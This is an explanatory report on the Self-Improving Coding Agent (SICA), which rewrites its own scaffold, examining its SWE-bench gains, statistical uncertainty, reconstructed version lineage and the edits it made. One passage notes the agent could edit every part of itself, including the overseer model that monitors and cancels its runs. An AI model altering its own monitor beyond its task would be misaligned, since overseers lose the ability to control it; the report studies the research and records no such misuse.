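# The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), a program that edits its own code

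## What the Self-Improving Coding Agent is

The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, is an AI program that does programming tasks and rewrites its own source code to do them better. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) ran it through fifteen rounds of self-editing and reported that its score on a sample of software-repair tasks rose from 17% to 53%. The program changed only the code around its language models, which stayed the same throughout.

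Maxime Robeyns and Laurence Aitchison were at the University of Bristol, and Martin Szummer was at the company iGent AI, where Robeyns also worked. They put the paper online on 21 April 2025 and revised it on 16 May. It was also one of four contributed talks in its session at a workshop on self-improving models at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference (ICLR, *Contributed talks 4x*, 2025). Workshop papers usually go through lighter review than a conference's main programme. No main-conference version seems to have followed. In April 2026, ML Anthology's *Aitchison, Laurence*, an index of Aitchison's publications, still listed SICA only as a workshop paper.

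### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once the model is in use. On its own, a model cannot open a file or run a test. An *agent* is a language model plus code that lets it take actions. The code sends the model a task description and a list of available tools. The model replies with text that includes a request, such as running a command. The code carries out the request, adds the output to the running text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model submits an answer.

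An agent's *scaffold*, which some authors call a harness, is everything in the agent except the model's weights. It includes the loop just described, the prompts, the tools and the rules for when to stop. SWE-agent, a well-known scaffold, has a file viewer that shows the model 100 lines at a time and an editing tool that checks the code for mistakes. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, write that such tools work better than standard shell commands. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect how many tasks a model solves. In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 solves 2.7% of the tasks in one coding benchmark with an early scaffold and 28.3% with another.

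People usually write scaffolds by hand, with much trial and error. But a scaffold is source code, which coding agents are built to edit. If someone gives an agent the folder containing its own scaffold and asks it to improve the code, the task is much like any other programming job. This is why Robeyns and colleagues expected the first truly self-improving agents to be coding agents.

SICA improves itself by editing its scaffold. It can't edit the weights of the models it uses, because they run on their makers' servers. It mostly uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with OpenAI's o3-mini for one specialised helper.

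Version 0 of the scaffold could open, close and overwrite files, run shell commands and use a calculator. A main agent divided the work among three sub-agents, one each for coding, general problem-solving and reasoning. Each sub-agent returned only a short result, which kept the main agent's context from growing too long. A separate model, the overseer, monitored the run and could send a warning to an agent that had drifted off its task, or cancel it. SICA could edit all of these parts, including the overseer.

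### One program in two roles

Research on automatic agent design often separates two roles. The *target agent* does the benchmark tasks. The *meta-agent* changes the target agent's code.

Suppose the target agent can change a file only by writing the whole file out again, which is slow and expensive. The meta-agent adds a tool that replaces a single line, and from then on the target agent gets through its repairs faster. The meta-agent gains nothing from this. It is a separate program with its own tools, and if it too writes out whole files, it will go on doing so. In SICA the two roles belong to one program. Once it has the new tool, it can use it on the benchmark tasks and also in the next round of work on its own code. (The example is close to life: SICA began with only an overwriting tool and soon wrote itself better ones.)

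Robeyns and colleagues contrast SICA with three earlier systems. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) runs a short program on its own source code. The program prompts GPT-4 for better versions of whatever code it is given and keeps the best one. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), a fixed meta-agent writes a series of new agents, each a single Python function, and all of them stay in a growing collection that later attempts can draw on. According to Robeyns and colleagues, Gödel Agent (Xunjian Yin and colleagues, 2024) has special tools for changing small parts of itself while it runs.

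Hu and colleagues point out that a method that alters only an agent's prompts can never produce an agent with a different sequence of steps. A search through programs doesn't have this limit, because a general programming language can in theory express any agent design. Their own meta-agent still filled in just one function inside a small framework they had written for it, while SICA could change its entire codebase.

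Robeyns and colleagues write that they believe SICA is the first work of its kind. The claim holds up if read narrowly. The Self-Taught Optimizer had already used a language model to improve itself about eighteen months earlier, but Zelikman and colleagues tested it on small algorithmic problems, and it could not have taken on an arbitrary software project. Gödel Agent's tests covered language understanding and mathematics. SICA was a general coding agent, and its authors measured it on coding benchmarks.

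### How one round works

Each round produces a new numbered version of the agent, called an *iteration*, and the main run went from iteration 0 to iteration 15. SICA first runs the newest version on a set of benchmarks and saves its code and results in an *archive* of all versions. The best version in the archive then acts as the meta-agent. It looks through the archive, chooses an improvement and writes it into its own code, which can take about an hour and produces the next version. If a change makes the agent worse, that version stays in the archive, but an older, better version does the next round of editing.

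"Best" here means the highest *utility*, a single number that combines benchmark score, dollar cost and running time:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / 10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300))

The score is between 0 and 1, the cost is in dollars per problem, and the time is in seconds. SICA cancels any attempt that reaches 300 seconds and halves that attempt's utility.

A correct solution that costs $2 and takes 150 seconds scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.825. A wrong answer with the same cost and running time still scores 0.325, so a version can move up the ranking without solving more tasks. Within the time limit, cutting the average running time by 60 seconds adds 0.05 to the utility, as much as raising the benchmark score by ten percentage points.

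The selection rule is also based on the assumption that the version with the best results will make the best next edit. This is plausible, since editing an agent is itself a coding task, but it may not be true. Zelikman and colleagues had already pointed out that an improver can get better at its given tasks without getting better at improving itself. Later researchers introduced the term *metaproductivity* for how good an agent's descendants are, as distinct from the agent's own score.

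### The benchmark behind the headline score

SICA's main run used four sets of tasks. The agent had created two of them at the authors' prompting, one on editing files and one on finding where a name is defined in code. The third came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition-style programming puzzles. The fourth came from SWE-bench Verified and produced the headline figures.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each is based on a problem that a user reported on the code-hosting site GitHub and the project's developers later fixed. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 with the creators of the original SWE-bench, after 93 software developers had screened 1,699 candidate tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests.

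One of the 500 tasks concerns Django, a framework for building websites, which wrongly accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Django checks each username against a pattern, and the pattern ended in a dollar sign. In Python, a dollar sign matches the end of a text, but it also matches the spot just before a final line break, so the faulty names got through. The developers' fix, which appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), changes two lines in one file to replace the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only the very end.

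An agent attempting this task receives the problem report and a copy of Django from before the fix. It has to find the right file, work out the cause and make the change without seeing the tests used to check the result. Some of these tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they check that the reported problem is gone. The rest passed both before and after, so a failure there means the agent has broken something else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

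A score on SWE-bench Verified is the percentage of tasks solved, with no partial credit. SICA was tested on a fixed random sample of 50 tasks, so each task is worth two percentage points. The reported scores of 17% and 53% would equal 8.5 and 26.5 tasks, so they cannot be plain counts of solved tasks out of 50.

Most of the tasks are small. Brand and Denain report that the developers who screened them estimated that 39% would take an experienced engineer less than fifteen minutes, and another 52% between fifteen minutes and an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django. A high score shows that an agent can fix modest, clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects, which is useful but much narrower than software engineering as a whole.

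The benchmark also became outdated quickly. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI had also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the problem texts or fixes from training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the two changed lines for the Django username task when given only the task's ID number. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a ranking that has since been archived, with a score of 97.0%. It used a minimal scaffold that gave the model a single tool.

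So 53% is no longer an impressive score. The rise from 17% remains more interesting, because every version of SICA used the same models on the same 50 tasks. Any answers Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned in training were already available at iteration 0.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, counts an agent as self-evolving only if it reuses its changes in later work and does better than its earlier self under comparable conditions, so a higher score alone is not enough. One doubt about SICA is whether its gains lasted from one iteration to the next and extended to tasks outside the sample. Its authors ranked versions partly by their results on the same 50 tasks that produced the headline score. By contrast, in their experiment on visual puzzles, Hu and colleagues searched with 20 questions and reported results on 60 *held-out* ones, which played no part in choosing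 between agents.

The other doubt is about what produced the gains. An agent that has five minutes per task can score higher because it edits files faster or because it reasons better about the bug. These two explanations would have different implications for *recursive self-improvement*, a process in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements.

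## The main run: which gains lasted

SICA's rise from 17% to 53% comes from a single run, which cost Robeyns and colleagues about $7,000 in model fees. They published the average scores of all sixteen versions, so readers can follow this run closely, but it gives little idea of how another would go.

Nearly all of the money seems to have gone to testing rather than editing. The published results include an average cost per problem for each of the sixteen versions, and these averages add up to about $32. Two of the four benchmarks had 50 problems each. If the other two were about the same size, testing every version on all four benchmarks would have cost roughly $6,500. The one successful editing session that the paper's appendix shows in detail cost about $6.

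### The four benchmarks

Robeyns and colleagues used 50 randomly chosen puzzles from LiveCodeBench alongside the 50 repair tasks. The puzzles involve little existing code to search and few files to change, so most of the difficulty is in finding an algorithm that works.

The other two benchmarks were synthetic, and their code was part of SICA's own codebase. One tested file editing, using commits (saved sets of changes) from the same Python projects that SWE-bench draws on. SICA looked for pairs of consecutive commits between which a file had changed more than trivially but had not been completely rewritten. The agent under test received the project as it stood at the first commit and the text the file should contain after the second, and had to make the edit. Its score measured how closely the finished file matched the target, so a score of 82% doesn't mean that the agent completed 82% of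 the edits.

The remaining benchmark tested whether the agent could navigate a codebase. The agent saw one place where a project used a symbol, such as a function name, and had to give the file, line and column of its definition. No version got more than 43% right. Robeyns and colleagues blame poor data, saying that some symbols came from outside libraries that weren't installed, so the agent had no definition to find.

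The table below gives the scores of nine of the sixteen versions. Cost and time are averages over all problems in the four benchmarks.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | File editing | Symbol location | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 65% | 82% | 35% | $1.91 | 130 s |
| 3 | 22% | 64% | 82% | 33% | $1.84 | 127 s |
| 4 | 38% | 54% | 88% | 31% | $2.70 | 148 s |
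| 8 | 27% | 64% | 93% | 33% | $2.03 | 129 s |
| 9 | 47% | 61% | 88% | 40% | $2.03 | 126 s |
| 12 | 44% | 64% | 91% | 38% | $1.58 | 104 s |
| 13 | 27% | 61% | 86% | 40% | $1.66 | 113 s |
| 14 | 53% | 67% | 94% | 34% | $2.20 | 117 s |
| 15 | 51% | 71% | 91% | 40% | $1.70 | 115 s |

### Three stretches

The SWE-bench Verified score rose unevenly. It stayed between 14% and 22% for versions 0 to 3, jumped to 38% at version 4, and then gradually fell to 27% by version 8. It reached 47% at version 9 and stayed in the forties until version 13, when it fell from 44% to 27%. The last two versions had the highest scores of the run.

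Averages over these stretches show the pattern more clearly, and they allow a comparison with the other benchmarks.

| Versions | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | File editing | Symbol location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 17.5% | 62.3% | 85.8% | 32.8% |
| 4 to 8 | 33.0% | 59.8% | 91.6% | 32.2% |
| 9 to 15 | 44.6% | 65.7% | 89.4% | 39.4% |

The average score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 27 percentage points from the first stretch to the last. The averages on the other three benchmarks rose by three to seven points. File editing started high and peaked at 96% in version 6. LiveCodeBench dipped in the middle and ended slightly above where it started.

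Symbol location has the smallest range of the four, but its rise looks lasting. No version before the ninth scored above 35%, and from version 9 onwards only version 14 scored below 38%. Version 9 was also the first to include a new tool for finding definitions in code, which may explain the rise.

Speed improved only in the third stretch, when the average time per problem fell to 116 seconds, from 133 in the first and 136 in the second. The average cost rose from $1.98 to $2.25, then fell to $1.88, slightly less than in the first stretch.

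Nine of the sixteen SWE-bench Verified scores, including the 17% and the 53%, are odd numbers, so they can't be simple percentages of 50 tasks solved, where each task would add 2 points. A copy of the project's documentation in *self_improving_coding_agent*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of research software, describes one file for the result of each problem and another for summary figures, but doesn't explain how the software calculates the summary figures from the results.

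There are at least two possible explanations. The software may have left out attempts that crashed, since 8 tasks out of 48 rounds to 17% and 26 out of 49 rounds to 53%. Or it may have given half credit for correct solutions when the agent ran out of time, since the utility formula also halves their value. Neither would change the overall results much, but if crashed attempts were left out, different versions were scored on slightly different sets of tasks.

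### How much could be chance

A score on 50 tasks is an estimate of how the agent would do on a much larger supply of similar tasks. The usual measure of its uncertainty is the standard error, which for a success rate *p* on *N* tasks is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

With 50 tasks, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for a score of 17% and about 7 points for a score of 53%. If the two scores came from separate samples, the standard error of their difference would be about 9 points. The rise of 36 points is four times that, so luck in the draw of tasks is very unlikely to explain all of it.

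Changes between single versions are less certain. The score rose from 22% to 38% between versions 3 and 4, but the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, so the jump is about 1.8 standard errors. By convention, a difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be called statistically significant. The drop from 44% to 27% at version 13 is also just short of that threshold.

Even these figures slightly understate the uncertainty. Aitchison, one of SICA's three authors, had examined this problem in another paper a month before SICA appeared. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known success rates and checked how often the textbook error bars contained the true rate. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. For small benchmarks, the paper recommends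 Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works better with little data. For SICA, the Wilson formula gives a range of about 9% to 30% for version 0 and 39% to 66% for version 14. The ranges don't overlap, but they are wide. The published scores for the main run have no error bars.

Every version attempted the same 50 tasks, but the calculation so far treats each version as if it had its own random sample. Sharing the tasks makes comparisons between versions more precise, because if one version solves a task that another fails, the difficulty of the task can't be the reason. Bowyer and colleagues give the formula for this paired case, which uses the difference between the two results on each task. Applying it requires knowing how many tasks a version gained and how many it lost.

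The jump from 22% to 38% was a net gain of eight tasks. If version 4 solved eight tasks that version 3 had failed and lost none, the standard error is about 5 points and the jump is clearly significant. If it gained thirteen and lost five, the standard error is about 8 points and the jump is right at the threshold of significance. The published averages don't distinguish between these cases.

Pairing also doesn't remove the noise that comes from the agent itself. An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because language models choose their words partly at random and a small early difference can change what the agent does later. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified with 60,000 attempts by three models in two scaffolds. An unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on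 the run. The standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points even at the setting that makes a model's output least random.

If each of those runs covered all 500 tasks, the same randomness is about three times as large on a sample of 50. An unchanged version of SICA would then typically score about 4.7 points above or below its average, and the difference between two such tests would have a standard deviation of nearly 7 points. Across fifteen comparisons with no real change, the largest difference would usually be around 14 points. The largest changes between consecutive SICA versions were bigger than that, but a 16-point jump is much less surprising when picked from fifteen comparisons than it would be alone.

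Another reason to doubt the jump at version 4 is that the edit that produced this version seems unlikely to have helped the agent repair Django. According to the list of edits, it simplified some tests to make the code easier to maintain.

The differences between the three stretches are much better supported than the single jumps. The scores have a standard deviation of about 3 points within the first stretch and about 5 within the second, roughly the spread that repeated tests of one unchanged agent would produce. The same is true of the third stretch if version 13 is excluded, since the other six scores range from 44% to 53%, with a standard deviation of just under 4 points. The gaps between the stretches are far too big to be this kind of noise. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears because the boundaries were chosen by looking at the scores, but moving a boundary by one version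 would not make the rise disappear.

On this reading, SICA improved twice, around version 4 and at version 9, and there is no good evidence that it improved on the repair tasks after that. Version 13 was probably a real setback, because it scored about 20 points below the average of the six versions around it, more than four times the estimated noise from one test to the next.

Another problem with the headline figure of 53% is that it is the highest of sixteen scores, and the top score in a group tends to belong to a version that was both good and lucky. If the six strong versions in the last stretch all had a true success rate of 47.5%, their average, the luckiest would be expected to score 53% or 54%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results, and recommends repeated independent runs before declaring one agent better than another.

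Comparing the first version with the last avoids this kind of selection, because version 15 wasn't chosen for its score. Between those two versions, the score rose from 17% to 51%. The stretch averages rose from 17.5% to about 45%, or to 47.5% without version 13. A gain of around 30 points is a fairer summary of the run than 36. It is still a large gain, and most of it came by version 9.

### Which versions became parents

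The fall at version 13 did no lasting harm because the version with the highest utility makes the next edit, so later versions do not build on a bad edit. To tell which gains were passed on, one needs to know each version's parent.

Robeyns and colleagues did not publish a family tree of the agent's versions, so this report reconstructs an approximate one from their published averages and utility formula. The reconstruction gives the four benchmarks equal weight. It also ignores the rule that halves the utility of attempts that run out of time, because the averages don't show how many did.

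Version 0, for example, has a mean benchmark score of 0.4975, an average cost of $1.91 and an average time of 130.2 seconds. Its utility is 0.249 for the score, 0.202 for the cost and 0.142 for the time, or about 0.593 in total. Doing the same for every version, and taking the highest utility so far as the parent at each round, gives this line of descent:

| Parent | SWE-bench Verified | Approximate utility | Versions it produced |
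|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0.593 | 1 |
| 1 | 14% | 0.598 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.600 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 6 | 37% | 0.618 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 9 | 47% | 0.639 | 10 |
| 10 | 46% | 0.667 | 11, 12 |
| 12 | 44% | 0.670 | 13, 14, 15 |
| 15 | 51% | 0.678 | none, as the run ended |

Later versions built directly on seven of the fifteen edits. They could still read about the other eight in the archive and borrow ideas from them.

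Version 14, which has the headline score of 53% on the repair tasks, is one of the versions that produced no successor. It was slower and more expensive than version 12, which had solved 44%. Its better benchmark scores added 0.014 to its utility relative to version 12, but its higher cost subtracted 0.016 and its longer running time 0.011. Version 12 therefore stayed ahead and produced version 15. This was version 14's only chance to become a parent. On these averages, it would have ranked above version 12 only if the repair tasks had carried more than half of the weight among the four benchmarks.

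Version 4 also did not become a parent. Its 38% on SWE-bench Verified was the best score so far, but it was the most expensive and second-slowest version of the run and had the lowest LiveCodeBench score. Later versions therefore probably did not inherit the first big gain on SWE-bench Verified. Version 1 did become a parent, although it solved fewer repair tasks than version 0. It was slightly faster and cheaper, and better at editing files.

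Utility, the measure that guided the run, rises modestly from 0.593 to 0.678, much less than the headline score does. About half of the gain in utility comes from SWE-bench Verified, and about a fifth from lower cost and shorter running time. The rest comes from small gains on the other three benchmarks.

Some of the choices were close to random. In this reconstruction, solving one more repair task adds 0.0025 to a version's utility. Version 3 led version 1 by less than 0.002, so a single task could have reversed their order. Version 12 led version 10 by less than 0.004, or about one and a half tasks. Chance variation in repair-task results alone would shift a version's utility by about 0.006 from one test to the next.

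Timeouts could also change the tree. A failed attempt that costs $2 and hits the time limit has a utility of 0.2, which the penalty cuts to 0.1. If one version timed out on an extra tenth of its problems, its average would drop by 0.01. The early part of the line is therefore uncertain, but the later part is firmer because version 9 beat all earlier versions by more than 0.02 and version 10 beat version 9 by nearly 0.03.

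If the tree is accurate, version 9 was an edit of version 6, and the edit raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 10 points, from 37% to 47%. Comparing version 9 with version 8, which scored 27%, makes the gain look twice as large. None of the fifteen edits produced a score that differed statistically significantly from that of its parent in the tree, using standard errors for separate samples.

The scores of version 9's descendants suggest that its gain was real. No version before it scored above 38%, but versions 10, 11, 12, 14 and 15, which all inherited its code, each scored at least 44%. Each new version took the whole test again, so these results serve as rough repeats. Version 13 was the only descendant that did not keep the gain.

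It is harder to tell which edit produced the earlier gain. Versions 4, 5 and 6 all appear to be children of version 3. They contained three different edits, yet they scored 38%, 30% and 37%, all well above their parent's 22%. It seems more likely that version 3 scored low through bad luck than that all three edits helped. If so, the real improvement came at least one edit earlier. Repeating version 3 on the same 50 tasks would have largely settled the question and cost about $100, based on its average price per problem.

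### What a single run leaves open

SICA was tested only on repair tasks that had also been used to develop it. The 50 tasks influenced both the choice among versions and the edits themselves. In the session in the paper's appendix, the editing agent first looked up the problems on which earlier versions had done best and worst, and used this to decide what to work on. An edit could therefore suit these 50 tasks better than others like them. Repeating the tests would not reveal this, because a version fitted to these tasks would do well on them every time.

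It is unclear how much this inflated the result. There were only sixteen versions to choose from, and general tools for editing and searching code should help on most Python projects, but some drop in performance on new tasks would still be normal. Another 450 tasks in SWE-bench Verified could have been used to check. Running the first and last versions on 100 of them would have cost about $700, a tenth of the cost of the run, even at twice the average price per problem.

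The starting score also depends on the test conditions. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the five-minute limit held down the results of the first versions. SICA's clock also kept running while it waited for Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers, so it could have solved fewer tasks on days when those servers were slow. Testing version 0 again at the end of the run, alongside version 15, would have ruled out server speed as a cause of the rise.

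The biggest unknown is how a second run would turn out. Robeyns and colleagues remark that SICA's early ideas tend to shape its later ones (path dependence). Their project's to-do list, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, includes reducing the variance of self-improvement runs because "early features often influence subsequent features". The word "often" suggests they saw this in more than one run, but they published full results for only one on coding tasks.

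Early edits can shape later ones because each new version inherits its parent's code, and the agent reads the record of earlier attempts before it decides what to do next. In the main run, the first edit was a tool for changing files, and ten of the fourteen listed edits involve file editing. These continued long after version 6 had reached 96% on the file-editing benchmark. The tool for finding definitions, which coincided with the more durable gain, did not appear until the ninth edit. A run that began with code search might have reached 45% much sooner, while a poor first idea might have led the agent to spend the $7,000 without reaching that score.

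## Better tools or better reasoning

SICA's gain of about 30 points could have come from better tools, which help the agent find the right code and change it without mistakes. It could also have come from speed, since a faster agent finishes more attempts within the five-minute limit. Or the agent may have become better at working out what is wrong with a program. Only the last would mean that SICA had found a way to get better reasoning from the same models. Robeyns and colleagues published two pieces of relevant evidence, a list of the edits in the main run and the results of a second run on mathematics and science questions.

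### The fourteen edits

The list covers the edits that produced versions 1 to 14. Ten concern changing files and four finding code. The table compares each new version with its probable parent in the reconstructed family tree. The time shown is the change in average time per problem across all four benchmarks.

| Edit | What it did | Group | Repair score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Added a "smart" editor that picks a way of changing a file | Editing | 17% → 14% | −6 s |
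| 2 | Added a quicker tool for overwriting files | Editing | 14% → 17% | +28 s |
| 3 | Improved the smart editor's use of diffs | Editing | 14% → 22% | +3 s |
| 4 | Simplified the tests for the diff checker | Editing | 22% → 38% | +21 s |
| 5 | Added a tool that extracts and summarises relevant code | Finding code | 22% → 30% | +8 s |
| 6 | Cleaned up the input to the smart editor | Editing | 22% → 37% | +7 s |
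| 7 | Tracked the state of files to verify edits | Editing | 37% → 33% | +1 s |
| 8 | Shortened the diffs in the editor's output | Editing | 37% → 27% | −6 s |
| 9 | Added a symbol finder that uses the syntax tree | Finding code | 37% → 47% | −8 s |
| 10 | Detected file-editing tasks and routed them separately | Editing | 47% → 46% | −19 s |
| 11 | Added special handling for files above 100 KB | Editing | 46% → 44% | +23 s |
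| 12 | Combined the symbol finder with a text search | Finding code | 46% → 44% | −3 s |
| 13 | Shortened diffs according to their context | Editing | 44% → 27% | +9 s |
| 14 | Made the combined symbol finder parse less code | Finding code | 44% → 53% | +13 s |

The list fits the family tree well, although the tree is based only on scores, costs and times. For example, edit 14 changes a file in the combined symbol finder from edit 12, and version 14 is a child of version 12 in the tree.

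None of the fourteen edits changes how the agent reasons. SICA did not add a planning step, a second attempt at a failed task or a review of the finished fix. Edit 10 comes closest because it changed how the main agent assigns work, but it applied to file-editing tasks and would not help with understanding a bug.

**Editing by diff.** At the start, SICA's only file-editing tool overwrote whole files. To change two lines in a 1,000-line file, the model had to write out all 1,000. If a line averages ten tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) and the model produces 50 tokens a second, this takes 200 seconds, two-thirds of the time allowed for the whole task. The model could also damage any of the 998 lines that should have stayed the same. The coding sub-agent's prompt told it not to write files "fully end-to-end in one go", even though its only editing tool worked that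 way.

A diff lists the lines to remove and the lines to add, usually with a few unchanged lines around them to mark the place. The model writes this short text, and ordinary code makes the change in the file. A two-line fix might take 100 tokens this way, compared with 10,000 for overwriting the file. Version 0 could already replace a single line by running a shell command, but the model had to come up with that approach itself and get the syntax right.

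**Finding a symbol through the syntax tree.** A text search for a function called `save` returns every line containing the word, including comments and places where the program uses the function. Python can parse a file into a syntax tree, in which each function, class or assignment is a separate node with a name and a position. Edit 9 added a tool that searches the tree for definitions only and returns the exact file, line and column. Parsing a large project takes time, so edit 12 used a fast text search to find candidates and then the tree to check them. Edit 14 limited the parsing to the relevant parts of a file.

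This tool returns exactly the answer required in the symbol-location benchmark. Robeyns and colleagues say it may have exploited the fact that their benchmarks were mostly in Python. But the tool should also help with repair tasks, because every project in SWE-bench Verified is in Python and an agent often has to find where a faulty function is defined.

### Edits and scores

If the tree is right, version 15 contains six of the listed edits (1, 3, 6, 9, 10 and 12) and a final, unlisted edit. Its repair score was 34 points higher than version 0's. The changes along this line add up to 19 points for the four editing edits, 8 for the two symbol finders and 7 for the unlisted edit. This division is rough because each step has a chance error of about 7 points.

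It also depends on leaving out the abandoned branches. Of all fourteen edits, on average, the ten that concern editing changed the repair score by only half a point, while the four that concern finding code raised it by six points. Those ten include both the biggest rises and the biggest falls.

The largest rise in the table followed edit 4, even though that edit only simplified some tests. Chance is still the most likely explanation, but version 4 also cost $2.70 per problem, 47% more than version 3, while processing slightly fewer tokens. Providers charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads, so version 4 probably wrote more. It may have reasoned at greater length or rewritten more files, but the averages don't show which.

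The repair score fell most after edit 8, by 10 points, and edit 13, by 17. Both edits shortened diffs to save tokens, but neither seems to have done so, since both versions used slightly more tokens per problem than their parents. The score may have fallen because the model could see less of the code around a change and so missed its own mistakes. Two cases are weak evidence, but if this explanation is right, a change to a tool affected the score while the model's ability stayed the same.

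The LiveCodeBench puzzles are a rough test of reasoning, since they require little search or editing. SICA's average score on them rose by about three points over the run, and better reasoning about code should have raised it more.

SICA's utility formula gave it little incentive to reason for longer. For example, a new version that tried every problem twice and picked the better answer might double the average time from 120 to 240 seconds and the cost from $2 to $4. The extra time would lower its utility by 0.10 and the extra cost by another 0.05, so it would have to raise its average benchmark score by 30 percentage points to break even.

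A similar system without this penalty did change its workflow. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a self-editing agent that used the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and chose which versions to build on by their benchmark scores and how many working descendants they already had. Like SICA, it developed better editing tools, but it also learned to make several attempts at a task and have another model choose the best. The lack of such changes in SICA's main run may therefore be due more to how it ranked versions than to the limits of self-editing.

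### A run on reasoning tests

Robeyns and colleagues used two sets of questions for the second run. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote to be difficult even for people using a search engine. Neither set requires the agent to repair an existing project, so a better file editor would help little.

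The starting agent used the same two models as in the main run. The reasoning sub-agent ran on o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

SICA now made edits aimed at reasoning. It added a geometry specialist, an independent checker for mathematical answers, a cross-validator and a component for systematic mathematical reasoning. It also added an algebra calculator built on the Python library SymPy. So the editing agent could come up with reasoning edits when the benchmarks required them.

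The later additions helped very little on AIME and GPQA Diamond, and Robeyns and colleagues call their benefit marginal. The starting system averaged 76% across the two tests. On its own, o3-mini scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond at its "high" effort setting, an average of 83%. The whole system, with its main agent, sub-agents and overseer, therefore scored about seven points lower than o3-mini, one of its components, can score alone. A lower effort setting inside the agent might explain some of this gap.

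Robeyns and colleagues found in the logs that in many attempts the main agent had passed the question to the o3-mini sub-agent, so the rest of the scaffold had little chance to affect the result. They also suspect that some of the new components, such as those added in versions 4 and 6, did harm. Reasoning models learn in training to work through a problem in a long chain of thought, and crude instructions about how to reason may interrupt it. This is a reasonable guess, but they report no test of it, such as running the same questions with and without each component.

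Extra checking also takes time. In an example from the paper's appendix, the agent works on a mathematical game. A first call to o3-mini takes 12 seconds and costs about one cent. A second sub-agent then works out an answer, and a third writes a program to check it. The program gives a different answer, so the main agent calls o3-mini again to choose between the two, and it picks the program's. The attempt takes 250 seconds in total and costs 71 cents. Such a check could correct a mistake, but the attempt comes close to the main run's five-minute limit.

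The small gain is weak evidence that scaffolds cannot improve reasoning. The system started at 76%, so it had only 24 points left to gain, compared with 83 on the repair tasks. A real gain of five points would also have been easy to miss on AIME, because with 30 questions and a success rate of 80%, the standard error is about 7 points.

The choice of model matters even more. o3-mini had already learned to break problems down and check its own work, which is much of what a reasoning scaffold is supposed to add. Robeyns and colleagues cite earlier research in which prompting strategies greatly improved models without this kind of training. A run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, on questions it usually got wrong, would have been a fairer test. The second run does suggest that a scaffold adds little when it mostly passes the work to a model that is already good at it.

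### The low start

Part of SICA's gain came from its low starting score. Robeyns and colleagues concede that the five-minute limit held down the early scores. In the revised version of their paper, they also say that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower costs, which ordinary SWE-bench scores don't reflect to the same degree.

The starting agent's tools were deliberately weak. The paper calls the agent "sophisticated", which fits its sub-agents and overseer, but the project's documentation, in the copy held by Ecosyste.ms, calls it a minimal agent that can "just about" improve itself. According to the documentation, it lacks efficient file-editing tools, developer tools for analysing code and advanced reasoning structures. In the main run, SICA added the first two but not the third.

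The published times fit poorly with the idea that speed produced most of the gain. The repair score rose after seven of the fourteen edits, and after six of those seven the agent was slower on average than its probable parent. Edit 10 saved the most time, 19 seconds per problem, but the repair score barely changed. If many attempts had still been running out of time, a saving of this size should have raised the score.

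However, these averages cover all four benchmarks, so they could hide a large effect on the repair tasks. If the benchmarks were the same size and version 0 had used its full 300 seconds on every repair attempt, an average of 74 seconds on the other three would produce the published figure of 130. A faster agent may also use the time it saves to run more tests, which would raise its score without lowering its average time.

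Some evidence suggests that SICA became more efficient. Between the first and last stretches of the run, the average number of tokens per problem hardly changed (from 258,000 to 266,000), but the average time fell by 13%. Models read text much faster than they write it, so this drop would be expected if later versions wrote less and read more. Later versions also reused more of the text that the models had already processed, which saves time too.

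### Human-built scaffolds around the same model

Other developers had already obtained much higher scores from the model SICA used, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reported that it scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's scaffold consisted of a prompt, a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. The model kept working until it ended the attempt itself or filled its context of 200,000 tokens. Many successful attempts took hundreds of steps.

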